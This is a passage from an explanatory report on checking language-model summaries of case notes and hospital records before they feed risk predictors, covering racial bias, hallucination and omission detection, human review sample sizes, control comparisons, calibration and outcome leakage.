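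All four name-recognition tools that the researchers tested missed Black clients' names more often than white clients' names. In case notes, the weakest tool found 61.5% of Black clients' first names and 72.8% of white clients'. The best tool found 97.2% of Black clients' full names and 98.9% of white clients', so it missed Black clients' names 2.5 times as often. The tools often failed on uncommon spellings and on names that are also ordinary words, such as "Ruby". If an agency used such a tool to look for relatives who could take in a child, it could overlook more relatives of Black children and place more of those children with strangers.

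The researchers also tested software that links mentions of the same person, problem or treatment. After training on the agency's notes, it found 83.6% of the problems in notes about mostly Black families and 81.6% in notes about mostly white families. It found 83.9% of the treatments and sources of support in the notes about mostly Black families and 86.1% in the others. A summariser with this pattern would emphasise Black families' problems and white families' treatments and support. But the test used only 49 notes about Black families and 31 about white families, and the overall results showed no statistically significant difference.

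Words such as "whooped" were also more common in notes about Black families, while "spanked" was not. Caseworkers often repeated the words of the people they interviewed, so some of these differences reflect how families speak. A summariser that kept the original wording would pass this clue to the family's race on to the predictor, but replacing both words with "hit" would remove it.

For the prediction test, Field and colleagues used an early version of the county's risk model, which had 818 structured columns. They added 1,000 columns for words in the family's notes from the previous year and trained a random forest to predict whether a child would be removed within two years. AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.763 overall, and from 0.698 to 0.719 among children who had notes.

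Overall, the researchers found little evidence that adding text worsened racial bias in the model's risk predictions, and by some measures it made the model fairer. Among children who stayed at home, the rate of wrong flags was 1.1 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children without text, and 0.4 points higher with it. The gap in the share of children flagged from each group also narrowed slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

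The results are less reassuring for the 29% of test cases that had notes. Among these, adding text widened the gap in false alarms between Black and white children from 2.7 to 6.2 points. The model was also less likely to miss Black children who were later removed than white children who were, and this gap grew from 0.9 to 4.4 points. With text, the model therefore flagged Black children with notes more readily, relative to white children with notes. Whether this is a harm or a benefit depends on whether a flag leads to useful help or an unnecessary investigation.

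Simply having notes also raised a child's score. Among children with notes who stayed at home, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 31.8% to 40.3% when it used text. A family has notes because the agency has dealt with it before, so the researchers warn that adding text could lead to repeated investigations of the same families. Even an accurate summary could have this effect, because its presence alone would indicate that the family had a history with the agency.

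The model's calibration also differed by race. Among children with the highest scores, the agency later removed a larger share of Black children than of white children, whether or not the model used text. The model may have underestimated the risk to Black children, or the agency may have been quicker to remove them. If the agency was quicker to remove them, a perfectly calibrated model would reproduce the agency's bias.

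### Why some studies find no added disparity

Two studies of language model rewrites and summaries had more favourable results, at least in part. Liu and colleagues found no significant change in fairness in their study of rewritten hospital notes. In the outreach audit by Lee and colleagues, summaries narrowed the average gap between groups for the fine-tuned model but widened it for the zero-shot models.

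These results are compatible with Rickman's. In the rewriting study, each predictor was trained and tested on the same kind of text, so it could adjust to regular patterns in the summariser's output. Changing the summariser after training would remove that advantage. Unequal omissions would also matter less when hospital notes contain repeated signs of the outcome, as they do for death, than when the prediction depends on a single fact, as in the worked example.

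The zero-shot models in the outreach audit could not adjust, which may partly explain their wider gaps. A more direct test would summarise both versions of Rickman's gender-swapped records, run a predictor on the summaries, and measure how often a person's score changed with their gender.

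## How can a summary be checked against the notes?

The best-tested way to find hallucinations is to split a summary into single claims and compare each one with the notes. Finding omissions takes a second pass, from the notes to the summary, and somebody has to decide which missing facts matter. Language models can do both comparisons, but they are much worse at finding omissions than at finding hallucinations. People therefore still need to check a sample, and it has to be larger than most teams would expect.

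### Scores based on a reference summary

The easiest checks score a summary against a reference rather than against the notes. The reference is usually a person's summary of the same case. ROUGE counts the words or runs of words that the two texts share. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so synonyms also count towards the score.

Suppose the reference contains the sentence "Teresa signed a housing application in April". On a simple version of ROUGE, which balances precision and recall for single words, "Teresa never signed a housing application in April" scores 0.93. "In April she applied for a place to live" scores only 0.38, although it is true. BERTScore would give the true sentence a higher score, but the "never" might barely lower the false sentence's score. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that both kinds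 of score track physicians' ratings of medical text poorly.

The notes used as the reference may also be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two datasets averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

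Physicians also include facts that the earlier notes lack. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) estimates that earlier records fully support only 18.8% of the facts in physicians' own summaries. Many of the remaining facts may be true, since physicians know what happened at the bedside, but a summariser would have to guess them.

### Checking each claim

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that checks a summary against a patient's whole record. It works in four steps:

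1. **Split the summary.** A language model rewrites the summary as short claims that state one fact each.
2. **Split the notes.** The model does the same to every note, and the software stores each fact with its date, the type of note and the type of author.
3. **Search.** For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 facts with similar meaning or wording.
4. **Judge.** A language model reads the claim beside those facts, marks it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

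"Not supported" covers claims that the notes contradict or only partly support, and "not addressed" means that the notes are silent. Applied to Teresa's summary, the method might give these results:

| Claim | Closest passage in the notes | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She signed a housing application in April | "T signed housing app" | Supported |
| She wants her own housing | "Might want housing" | Not supported |
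| A substance use counsellor supports her | None | Not addressed |
| She has multiple sclerosis | "Reports MS, no meds" | Supported |

The last verdict may be wrong, because a judge is likely to read "MS" as the summariser did, especially if the same model does both jobs. In the VeriFact study, one model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, with three clinicians per statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. For summaries by a language model, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) contains the labelled statements, so other teams can test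 their checkers on them.

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But VeriFact had an advantage in the comparison, because it was scored against a consensus, which removes much of each clinician's individual error, while clinicians were scored against each other. If clinicians made mistakes independently, two who agreed on 88.5% of claims would each be right about 94% of the time, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For whole sentences, the same calculation gives about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.

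A checker with high agreement can also still miss many errors. In the paper's example summary, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. If that is typical, a checker that approved everything would be right about 90% of the time and catch no errors. Unsupported claims are hard to judge, even for people. When at least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported" for a single claim in a model's summary, the clinicians' agreement was only 34%.

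Each step can introduce mistakes. The model took a sentence that listed several tests and their results and extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. Agreement was still rising when the system retrieved 50 facts per claim, so the judge had probably missed some relevant passages. VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it can mark a false claim as supported if clinicians have copied a mistake forward.

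The judge's instructions need to cover hedged wording. In their study of AI summaries inserted into hospital records, Liu and colleagues told the judge to treat certainty as part of a claim and not to accept a claim just because it was medically plausible. Under the first instruction, "wants her own housing" contradicts "might want housing".

Negative claims need a separate search, because there may be no passage to cite for something that did not happen. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes and accepts a "no" only after searching the whole note for evidence of the symptom. A similar search could catch a summary that lists "no known drug allergies" for a patient whose notes mention one.

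Some checkers score each sentence, and the team has to choose the score at which a person reviews it. *CARE* describes a way to set this cut-off using documents with known errors, so that on average no more than a chosen share of documents, such as 15%, contains an unflagged hallucination. In 46 documents that clinicians had annotated, the method flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated.

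### Looking for what is missing

Claim checking cannot find omissions, because it examines only the claims that appear in the summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five hallucinations.

Fox and colleagues, who work for an AI evaluation company, found that asking a language model to compare a summary with the notes and say whether anything important is missing barely works. They built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error, and had eight versions of a judge score both. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

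In practice a judge has one note and no intact copy to compare it with. The version that had done best at comparing pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one. A judge from another model family, which was also given room to reason, flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of the others. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes a similar weakness in judges of chatbots' medical answers. On one clinician-labelled set, judges separated complete from incomplete answers with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.56.

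A missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. With a separate check for each fact, the method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of notes without one. With the whole procedure in one prompt, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both versions failed when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, but that matters less for prediction because the predictive model still receives it.

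The list also has to distinguish important details, such as Teresa's hospital stay, from trivial ones, such as her socks. Without guidance, two leading models barely agreed on which details were important (kappa 0.18). With written grading rules, kappa was 0.66, but the researchers tested the rules with a different pair of models.

Lin and colleagues instead learned what matters from clinicians' past summaries. They used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would reflect. For each new summary, their system picks the 100 sentences with the highest predicted importance, uses a language model to check whether the summary covers them, and lists any that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

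Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the averages were 3.3 and 0.7.

These figures show how many of the flagged omissions were real, but not how many real omissions the system missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that the researchers' labels counted as important, so the system probably missed a lot. It also learns from what clinicians tell each other, which may not be what predicts an outcome. If hospital doctors rarely mention where a patient lives, the system will rank housing as unimportant.

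An organisation without an archive of good summaries can ask its staff to name the important facts. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had physicians choose three key facts for each of 30 patients. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary contained each fact. Agreement between their verdicts and the majority view of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for one summariser and 0.75 for another. For the first summariser, a single physician's agreement with the rest of the panel averaged 0.67.

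The models did well because somebody had already told them what to look for. The method revealed large gaps in the summaries. GPT-4o included only 48% of the key facts when it summarised all the notes at once, and 65% when it went through them one at a time and revised its draft. However, the check covers only the facts that someone has chosen. If an outreach worker chose Teresa's signed application, hospital stay and missed evaluation, the check would not detect the loss of a fourth fact.

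Catching nearly every omission can take almost as much work as reading the notes. The method in *CARE* had to show reviewers 62% of the original sentences in one set of long hospital records and 66% in another to find about 90% of the omissions. In a small trial, its flags raised the share of omissions that clinicians noticed from 50.4% to 60.3%.

### Structured ratings by people

A person can also judge qualities that a list of claims does not capture, such as whether a summary gives a fair picture of someone's situation. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a rating form for this purpose, PDSQI-9. Physicians use a five-point scale to rate how accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct a summary is, and how well it cites its sources and draws the facts together. They also rate whether it avoids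 stigmatising language, but not on the five-point scale.

Seven physicians trained on example cases and then completed 779 ratings of 200 summaries. Each rating took about ten minutes, and a typical patient's notes were about 3,000 words long. Rating a summary of an 18,000-word child welfare file would take much longer.

The physicians' intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.867, but this figure is for the panel's average rating. By the standard conversion, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.48 if the panel had seven members and 0.57 if it had five. The researchers had also told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries so that quality would vary widely. Raters would probably agree less about summaries that were all fairly good.

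A rating of 3 for accuracy does not show which claim is false, and good organisation may not improve predictions at all. In DistillNote, the shortest summaries scored best for avoiding fabrication but gave the worst predictions. The PDSQI-9 study also excluded psychiatry notes, which are probably more like social workers' notes than most hospital records are.

### Language models as judges

Croxford and colleagues had language models fill in the same form. On 40 test summaries, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians. This figure compares the median of seven runs with the median of seven physicians, so it also describes panels rather than individuals. The model took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary.

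Other results are less encouraging. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, which an organisation can run on its own machines, as judges of German clinical texts. For each type of task, they chose a model that agreed well with the experts. If these models replaced the experts, 57.2% of ratings and 41.7% of choices between two texts would change, and the models would miss 10% of major or critical errors.

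Many of the changed ratings may have been only one point apart, but the judge tended to rate accuracy too high and thoroughness too low. A team relying on it might therefore accept inaccurate summaries and reject complete ones.

The judges also responded to features unrelated to truth. Reversing the order of two texts changed between 17% and 34% of their choices. The experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while the chosen judge did so in 66.3%. Judges may therefore be too lenient with summaries by other language models. Detailed rules for each criterion often made the judges' ratings worse, although examples of good ratings improved the ratings of several models.

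Raw agreement can make these judges, and VeriFact, look more reliable than they are. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Pakull and colleagues cite a later figure of 93.2% agreement for VeriFact and warn that such overall figures can hide failures on particular criteria.

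An overall score can also fail to reflect a single serious error. Standard quality scores, for example, barely changed when a summary repeated a planted diagnosis. Claim-by-claim verdicts are more useful because a person can check each one against the relevant passage in the notes and overrule the judge.

### Summaries that quote the notes

A summary is easier to check if each statement comes with the passage behind it. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this, designed with social workers at a San Francisco safety-net hospital, which serves people with little access to other care. The 23 social workers together spent more than 300 hours a week reading charts before meeting patients. They summarized the charts in their heads, so there were no written summaries to compare with the tool's.

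The team began with a free-form summary but found it too hard to specify and evaluate. They replaced it with 15 attributes, including housing, food insecurity and safety. GPT-4o extracts each attribute from the notes, along with supporting quotes. A green tick means people have tested that attribute, and an orange tick means the social worker should check the quotes.

On 85 notes, the tool agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. A language model judge agreed with the annotators 92% of the time, but a separate test showed that it was misleading about two attributes. In that test, the judge agreed with the tool on 99% of patient contacts and 92% of reasons for a consultation, while the annotators agreed with the tool on only 72% and 65%.

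Accurate quotes don't guarantee that a model has interpreted the notes correctly. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* (2024), researchers used GPT-4 to look for housing instability in 25,217 notes about 795 pregnant women. They prompted it to copy out its evidence word for word before choosing a label. They found no invented quotes in the answers they reviewed, but they sometimes disagreed with GPT-4's reading of a passage. For example, one woman was renting from a methamphetamine dealer while her boyfriend arranged for them to move. The researchers considered her housing unstable, but GPT-4 labelled it stable.

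GPT-4 found 92.4% of the notes that showed current or past instability, compared with 70.2% for the human readers. Of the notes GPT-4 flagged, 85.0% did show instability, compared with 97.1% of those the human readers flagged. The researchers had used GPT-4's answers to look for cases they had missed, which may have made GPT-4 look better in the comparison. They still considered it essential for a person to review the results before anyone used them in a patient's care.

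Ordinary software can confirm that a quote is real by searching the notes for the exact words. This check would expose an invented quote about Teresa's counsellor, but it would miss a claim that overstates a real quote, such as "wants her own housing" supported by "Might want housing". It would also miss a quote that is out of date. "No ID yet" is an exact quote from 2 April, but Teresa's birth certificate arrived three weeks later. Checking quotes also can't show what the summary left out.

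### How many summaries to check by hand

A clean result from a small sample proves less than it seems to. Suppose reviewers check 300 claims and find no errors. If errors are independent and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

Up to about 1% of claims could therefore be wrong. (Dividing 3 by the number of claims gives nearly the same answer.) If each summary contains 12 claims, the share of summaries with at least one error could be as high as

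1 − (1 − 0.01)¹² ≈ 0.11

For a charity with 2,000 clients, that would mean about 220 faulty summaries after a test that found no faults.

However, claims from one file are not independent, because they share the same abbreviations, caseworkers' habits and gaps. If the summariser confuses a child's father with his stepfather, every claim about either man may be wrong. If errors in the same summary have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction divides the 300 claims by 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2. That leaves the equivalent of 94 independent claims and raises the bound on the error rate from 1% to about 3% per claim.

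Counting whole summaries avoids this problem. The 300 claims came from 25 summaries, and finding no errors in 25 summaries gives an upper bound of 11% on the share of summaries that contain an error, however the errors cluster within them. The summaries still have to be a random sample of different people's files. Fox and colleagues similarly treated each consultation, rather than each note, as the unit in their statistics.

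Checking more files is therefore more useful than checking more claims from the same files. To show that fewer than 1% of summaries contain an error, a team would have to check about 300 summaries, or 3,600 claims, and find no errors. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, that would take one person almost 150 hours.

These bounds also hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If a check caught 36.9% of summaries with an omission, as the single-prompt method did for consultation notes, the upper bound after 25 clean results would be about 31%.

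Random samples are especially poor at finding rare, serious errors. Suppose 2% of clients have a suicide attempt in their notes, and the summariser omits the attempt for one in ten of these clients. Only one summary in 500 would have this error, so a random sample of 25 would miss it 95% of the time. Even a random sample of 300 files would include only about six clients with a recorded attempt.

For a targeted sample, staff can use the structured record or a keyword search to find files that contain the fact in question. Kothari and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely a note was to contain each attribute, then gave notes with a higher likelihood a higher chance of selection. Every note had at least a small chance, so the sample could include cases that the model had wrongly ruled out.

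They aimed for at least five examples of each attribute. Five examples are enough to reveal a common fault, but if none contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is still 45%. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 error-free examples. A team should report these results separately from those of the random sample, because a targeted sample does not represent the whole caseload.

The limit on unflagged errors in *CARE* is an average over all documents, so it is not guaranteed for each group of clients. To be confident that no more than 11% of summaries are faulty in either the north or the south outreach team, a charity would need to check 25 summaries from each team and find none faulty.

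## What test should a summary pass before it becomes an input?

A summary should lead to better predictions than the structured record alone or the record with a summary of another person's notes attached. It should also do better than text of the same length copied from the notes, because copied text is less likely to contain errors. A developer can test this by running the same predictor on the same people several times and changing only the text. Checking the summary's claims can't replace this test, because an accurate summary may still leave out whatever predicts the outcome.

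### Six versions of one prediction

Oss Boll and colleagues trained the same models on full notes and on summaries, which shows how much predictive value a summary loses. But they don't report whether the first 87 words of a note would have predicted heart failure as well as an 87-word summary. Lee and colleagues compared the outreach record with and without summaries and tested no other text. A fuller test has six versions, all of which include the structured record. Suppose a charity predicts which clients will find housing and gets these invented results:

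| Text added to the record | AUROC | What a comparison with the summary shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | How much the summary adds |
| Another client's summary | 0.71 | How much of the gain depends on facts about this client |
| Latest notes, cut to the summary's length | 0.73 | Whether summarising is better than cutting |
| Sentences copied from the notes, same total length | 0.76 | Whether rewriting helps, or only choosing the right sentences |
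| The client's own summary | 0.77 | – |
| Full notes | 0.79 | How much the predictor loses by not reading everything |

Adding the summary to the record gives a gain of 0.07. Adding another client's summary gives a gain of 0.01, so about 0.06 comes from facts about the right client. But sentences copied from the notes do almost as well as the summary without rewording anything, so this charity should probably use them instead.

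If the predictor had scored lower with the full notes than with the summary, it would have been failing to use facts it already had, because a summary contains no extra information. A larger predictor might then help more than a better summary.

Where the software cuts the notes can change the result. Many doctors write notes in a fixed order that ends with the plan for the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Villamar and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes*, point out that a 512-token limit could remove the whole plan. Half of the notes in their study had more than 1,019 tokens. A developer should therefore test the end of the text as an alternative to the beginning, and compare the summary with whichever works better.

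A language model can choose which sentences to copy, and ordinary software can confirm that each one appears in the notes. Randomly chosen sentences are a useful extra control. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* includes a random control and reports that language models extracted facts more accurately from notes with repeated text removed than from notes with the same amount of text removed at random. The choice of what to remove therefore mattered, as well as the shorter length.

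The developer needs to put the same effort into every version, or the summary may perform best only because the alternatives were weak. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues predicted whether 14,021 children and young people would have another seizure. They tried more than 600,000 combinations of settings for the models that used structured data, but did no such search for the language models that used notes. The language models still performed much better, with an AUROC of 0.897 against 0.725.

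The record-only version matters most when a system combines text with structured data, because a strong overall score may come more from the record than from the summary. In RASPER, which trains its summariser on prediction results, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues found that removing the component that reads diagnosis and treatment codes hurt predictions more than any other change to the system's components.

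### Why include another person's summary?

Another person's summary can serve as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial. It has the usual length, style and vocabulary but describes someone else. If it improves predictions as much as the correct summary does, the improvement does not come from information about the individual.

*Predictive Credit* (2026) used this control for forecasts of machine-learning experiments. A language model forecast 144 cases from a basic description alone, with a note about the right case, or with a note about a different one. Neither kind of note clearly changed the average error. Notes about the right case seemed to improve the ranges the model gave around its forecasts, lowering a penalty score from 0.679 to 0.636, but notes about the wrong case lowered it almost as much, to 0.639. Without the wrong-case notes, the improvement would have looked like evidence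 that the facts in the notes were useful.

Extra text can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. With the explanations, the models reported more confidence but were no more accurate. Explanations taken from other cases had a similar effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. A charity should therefore check whether swapping in another client's summary pushes risk scores towards 0 or 1.

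The borrowed summary should come from a client of similar age and gender, with a file of similar length. Otherwise, a "he" in a woman's summary might lead the predictor to disregard the text. The charity must not use outcomes to choose the match. A close match may still help a little by giving a zero-shot model a general picture of outreach clients. *Predictive Credit* took its borrowed notes from cases in the same task, so they may have helped in this way. If a summary provides only general background, one fixed paragraph in the prompt would take less work.

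A fine-tuned predictor needs separate training for each version of the text. If the charity trained it on the right summaries and swapped them only for the final test, the wrong facts would mislead it. The drop in accuracy would then measure how heavily the predictor relies on the summaries, not how much they help.

### Comparing results person by person

The predictor should be tested with and without summaries on the same people, because some people's outcomes are easier to predict than others'. Suppose it is right about 140 of 200 clients with the record alone and 150 with summaries, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If these results came from two separate groups of 200, the difference would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

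The margin of error is smaller when the charity compares the results client by client. Suppose both versions are right for 135 clients and wrong for 45, while the summary version alone is right for 15 and the record version alone is right for five. Only those last 20 clients affect the difference, and the margin falls to about 4 points. The same 5-point gain is now unlikely to be due to chance.

AUROC depends on the ranking of the whole group, so its margin of error needs another method. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* used a paired bootstrap. The software drew patients at random from the test group, allowing repeats, until it had a new group of the same size. It calculated that group's AUROC with each version of the notes and recorded the difference, then repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error. For readmission at Stanford,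 the difference was 0.0003, with an interval from −0.0052 to 0.0059.

This method kept the trained predictors fixed, so the interval doesn't include variation between training runs. A charity that fine-tunes a model should train each version several times. If some people appear in the data more than once, it should also draw people rather than records, and put all of a person's records in either the training data or the test data.

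A summary may be much worse than the notes even if the difference is not statistically significant, because a small test can miss a large loss. The charity should decide before the test how much loss it would accept. If the limit is 0.02 in AUROC, the whole confidence interval for the difference (the summary's score minus the notes' score) should lie above −0.02.

### Summarising the same notes more than once

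A language model may write a different summary each time it reads the same notes. Suppose five summaries of Teresa's notes lead to risk scores of 0.64, 0.58, 0.66, 0.49 and 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.60, she would get help in three of the five runs. A test should report how many people would get different decisions from one run to another, because the average score across the caseload can stay steady while individual scores change a lot.

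The variation between repeat runs can be larger than the effect under study. When Liu and colleagues inserted AI summaries into hospital records, the damage to later summaries was about half the normal variation between runs. They could detect it because they compared versions of the same 300 records. In *Predictive Credit*, repeat forecasts from the right note differed by about 0.010, roughly twice as much as repeat forecasts from the description alone.

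A bootstrap should keep all of a client's summaries together, because five summaries for each of 71 clients still describe only 71 clients. The test should also match the planned use, so a charity that will generate one summary per client should test how well a single summary works rather than the average of five.

### Results for each group, and calibration

An overall score can hide whom summaries help or harm. *DeliMF* (2026) describes a system that predicts delirium in intensive care from structured data and radiology reports, but 44.6% of the patients had no report. Adding text did not significantly raise AUROC for the whole group, but it did significantly raise AUPRC among patients with reports. A charity should likewise check scores separately for clients with many notes, few notes and none, and for each gender, ethnic group and outreach team.

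Some groups will be too small for a reliable error rate. Lee and colleagues compared results only for men and women, although the outreach dataset also has a category for transgender clients. Staff can read the notes and summaries of everyone in a small group, which may reveal a repeated mistake.

The charity should also check calibration in every group, because a predictor can rank people well and still give useless scores. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They hid words in the notes that might reveal the answer. Three of their four models then had AUROCs of about 0.9 but predicted that nobody would go home the next day, because no patient's score reached the cut-off.

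Cho and colleagues describe the new scores as better calibrated, partly because the Brier score improved. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It fell from 0.09 to 0.02 for the best original model. But the published figures imply that about 22% of patients went home the next day in the first test and only 4% in the second, where giving every patient a 4% chance would score about 0.04. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the change in patients. A paired comparison would have avoided this by using the same patients in both tests.

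### When the text reveals the outcome

Leakage occurs when a predictor's input contains information that nobody would have at the time of a real prediction. *ClinStructor* gives the obvious example of predicting death from notes that include "the patient has passed away". Filtering notes by date removes most text like this, but not all of it.

Clinicians can start a note before an event and finish it afterwards. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that, in the task of predicting death, about 5% of clearly identified admission notes in MIMIC-III were not final before the event. They conclude that text-based methods are poorly suited to predicting short-term outcomes. In their own study, a seizure had to come at least a week after the first to count as another.

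Even a few such notes can distort a comparison. Suppose a predictor has a true AUROC of 0.80, but the notes give away the outcome for 5% of the positive cases. If the predictor ranks those cases first, its AUROC rises to

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81

That is as large as the summary's advantage over copied sentences in the invented test. Comparing versions of the text does not cancel out the error either, because a summariser is likely to keep a sentence about a death and drop the routine details around it, which makes the sentence easier for the predictor to detect. The summary could then outperform the full notes only because it exposes the leak more clearly.

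*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information that was visible when the prediction would have been made. For case notes, this means saving the text as it stood at that cut-off. If a database keeps only final versions, the developer can exclude any note completed after the cut-off.

The same restriction applies to the summariser. An agency may already have summaries that help caseworkers catch up on a file, but if they were generated from the whole file, they may draw on later events. If Teresa's file included a June entry about moving into a flat, a summary of the spring might describe her April application as "the first step towards her new home". The software has to withhold later entries from the summariser, because an instruction to ignore them is not enough.

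Nwankwo and colleagues summarised notes from before and after a period of outreach, and used the two sets of summaries for different purposes. They used the later summaries to help work out what had happened to clients, which is legitimate when estimating the effect of outreach. The same summaries would be leakage in a prediction made before the outreach began.

Discharge summaries are risky inputs for predicting anything that happens during the same hospital stay. Oss Boll and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only the sections about a patient's condition on admission, such as medical history and first complaints. But a doctor who writes those sections at the end of a stay already knows the diagnosis and may describe the first symptoms differently. Notes that clinicians completed on admission would be a safer test.

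Notes written before the outcome can also contain clues to it. A doctor who expects to send a patient home may write "home tomorrow". *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that filtering by date, dropping discharge summaries and deleting obvious words can all miss indirect signs of such plans. Using a note that existed at the cut-off is not strictly leakage, but the prediction may still be useless because the staff already know the plan.

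*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide for developers, gives the example of predicting death when a family has already decided to withdraw a ventilator. The model then detects the family's decision instead of forecasting the death. The guide recommends defining the outcome more carefully, for instance by counting a transfer to palliative care as well as death, and excluding data from after the event.

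The choice of notes can also reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict. Cho and colleagues used only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but used notes up to two days before discharge for patients who stayed longer. A note from the day after surgery could therefore only belong to a patient who stayed longer. Using only notes from the day of surgery for everyone would have removed this clue.

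Structured records can leak too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects an earlier study that predicted death in intensive care. The researchers had given their model each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until the stay ends, so they replaced all their earlier results. They also removed diagnosis codes, because the codes had no dates and hospitals usually assign them at discharge. A leak in the record raises the score of every version of the model in a test and can hide a real benefit of using the summary.

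Public datasets bring a further risk, because a language model may have been trained on the test records. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used Clinical Longformer, which was trained on MIMIC-III notes. That did not affect their test, which used another hospital's patients, but a test of the same model on MIMIC-III would reuse text from its training, some of which could describe how a patient's stay ended. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent records, written after the model's training data ends.

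Two simple tests can expose many leaks. The developer can read the cases that the predictor scored most confidently, where leaked outcomes tend to collect, or move the cut-off a few days earlier. A sudden drop in accuracy after moving the cut-off would suggest that the predictor depended on text written close to the event, though some of that text may be legitimate.

### Spending expert labels where they matter

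All these comparisons need a correct outcome for each person. The outreach charity's records show housing placement, but only the notes show progress towards a housing application, so someone has to read them and judge each client's progress. If the language model that writes the summaries also makes these judgements, it may make the same mistakes in both. For example, if it overlooks signed applications in both tasks, a predictive model that uses its summaries could seem to predict progress accurately.

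In the 2026 version of their paper, Nwankwo and colleagues measured this problem on 379 notes. Twelve social work master's students had labelled notes on a progress scale from −1 to 4, and the researchers reconciled their labels. The table shows how far the models' average scores fell above or below the reconciled labels. The researchers merged some neighbouring levels, so accuracy is higher here than it would be on the full scale.

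| Model | Notes with little progress | Notes with more progress | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B, untuned | −0.12 | −0.92 | 68.3% |
| Qwen3, 235B, untuned | −0.10 | −0.78 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31B, fine-tuned | −0.05 | −0.53 | 74.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12B, fine-tuned | +0.05 | −0.33 | 82.6% |

The 235B model is about 20 times the size of the 12B model but recorded progress almost as poorly. Fine-tuning the small model on the students' labels removed nearly two-thirds of its shortfall on notes with more progress. That group had only 80 notes, but the improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A modest set of good labels may help a charity with a limited budget more than a larger model would.

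Nwankwo and colleagues also studied which cases to label when money is short. Their method works in two batches. In the first, experts label a random selection. The researchers use those labels to estimate which outcomes are hardest to predict, and use the structured record to estimate how likely each client was to receive the amount of outreach that they did. In the second batch, experts concentrate on clients with uncertain outcomes or an unusual amount of outreach for someone like them. The ideal chance of labelling a client is proportional to

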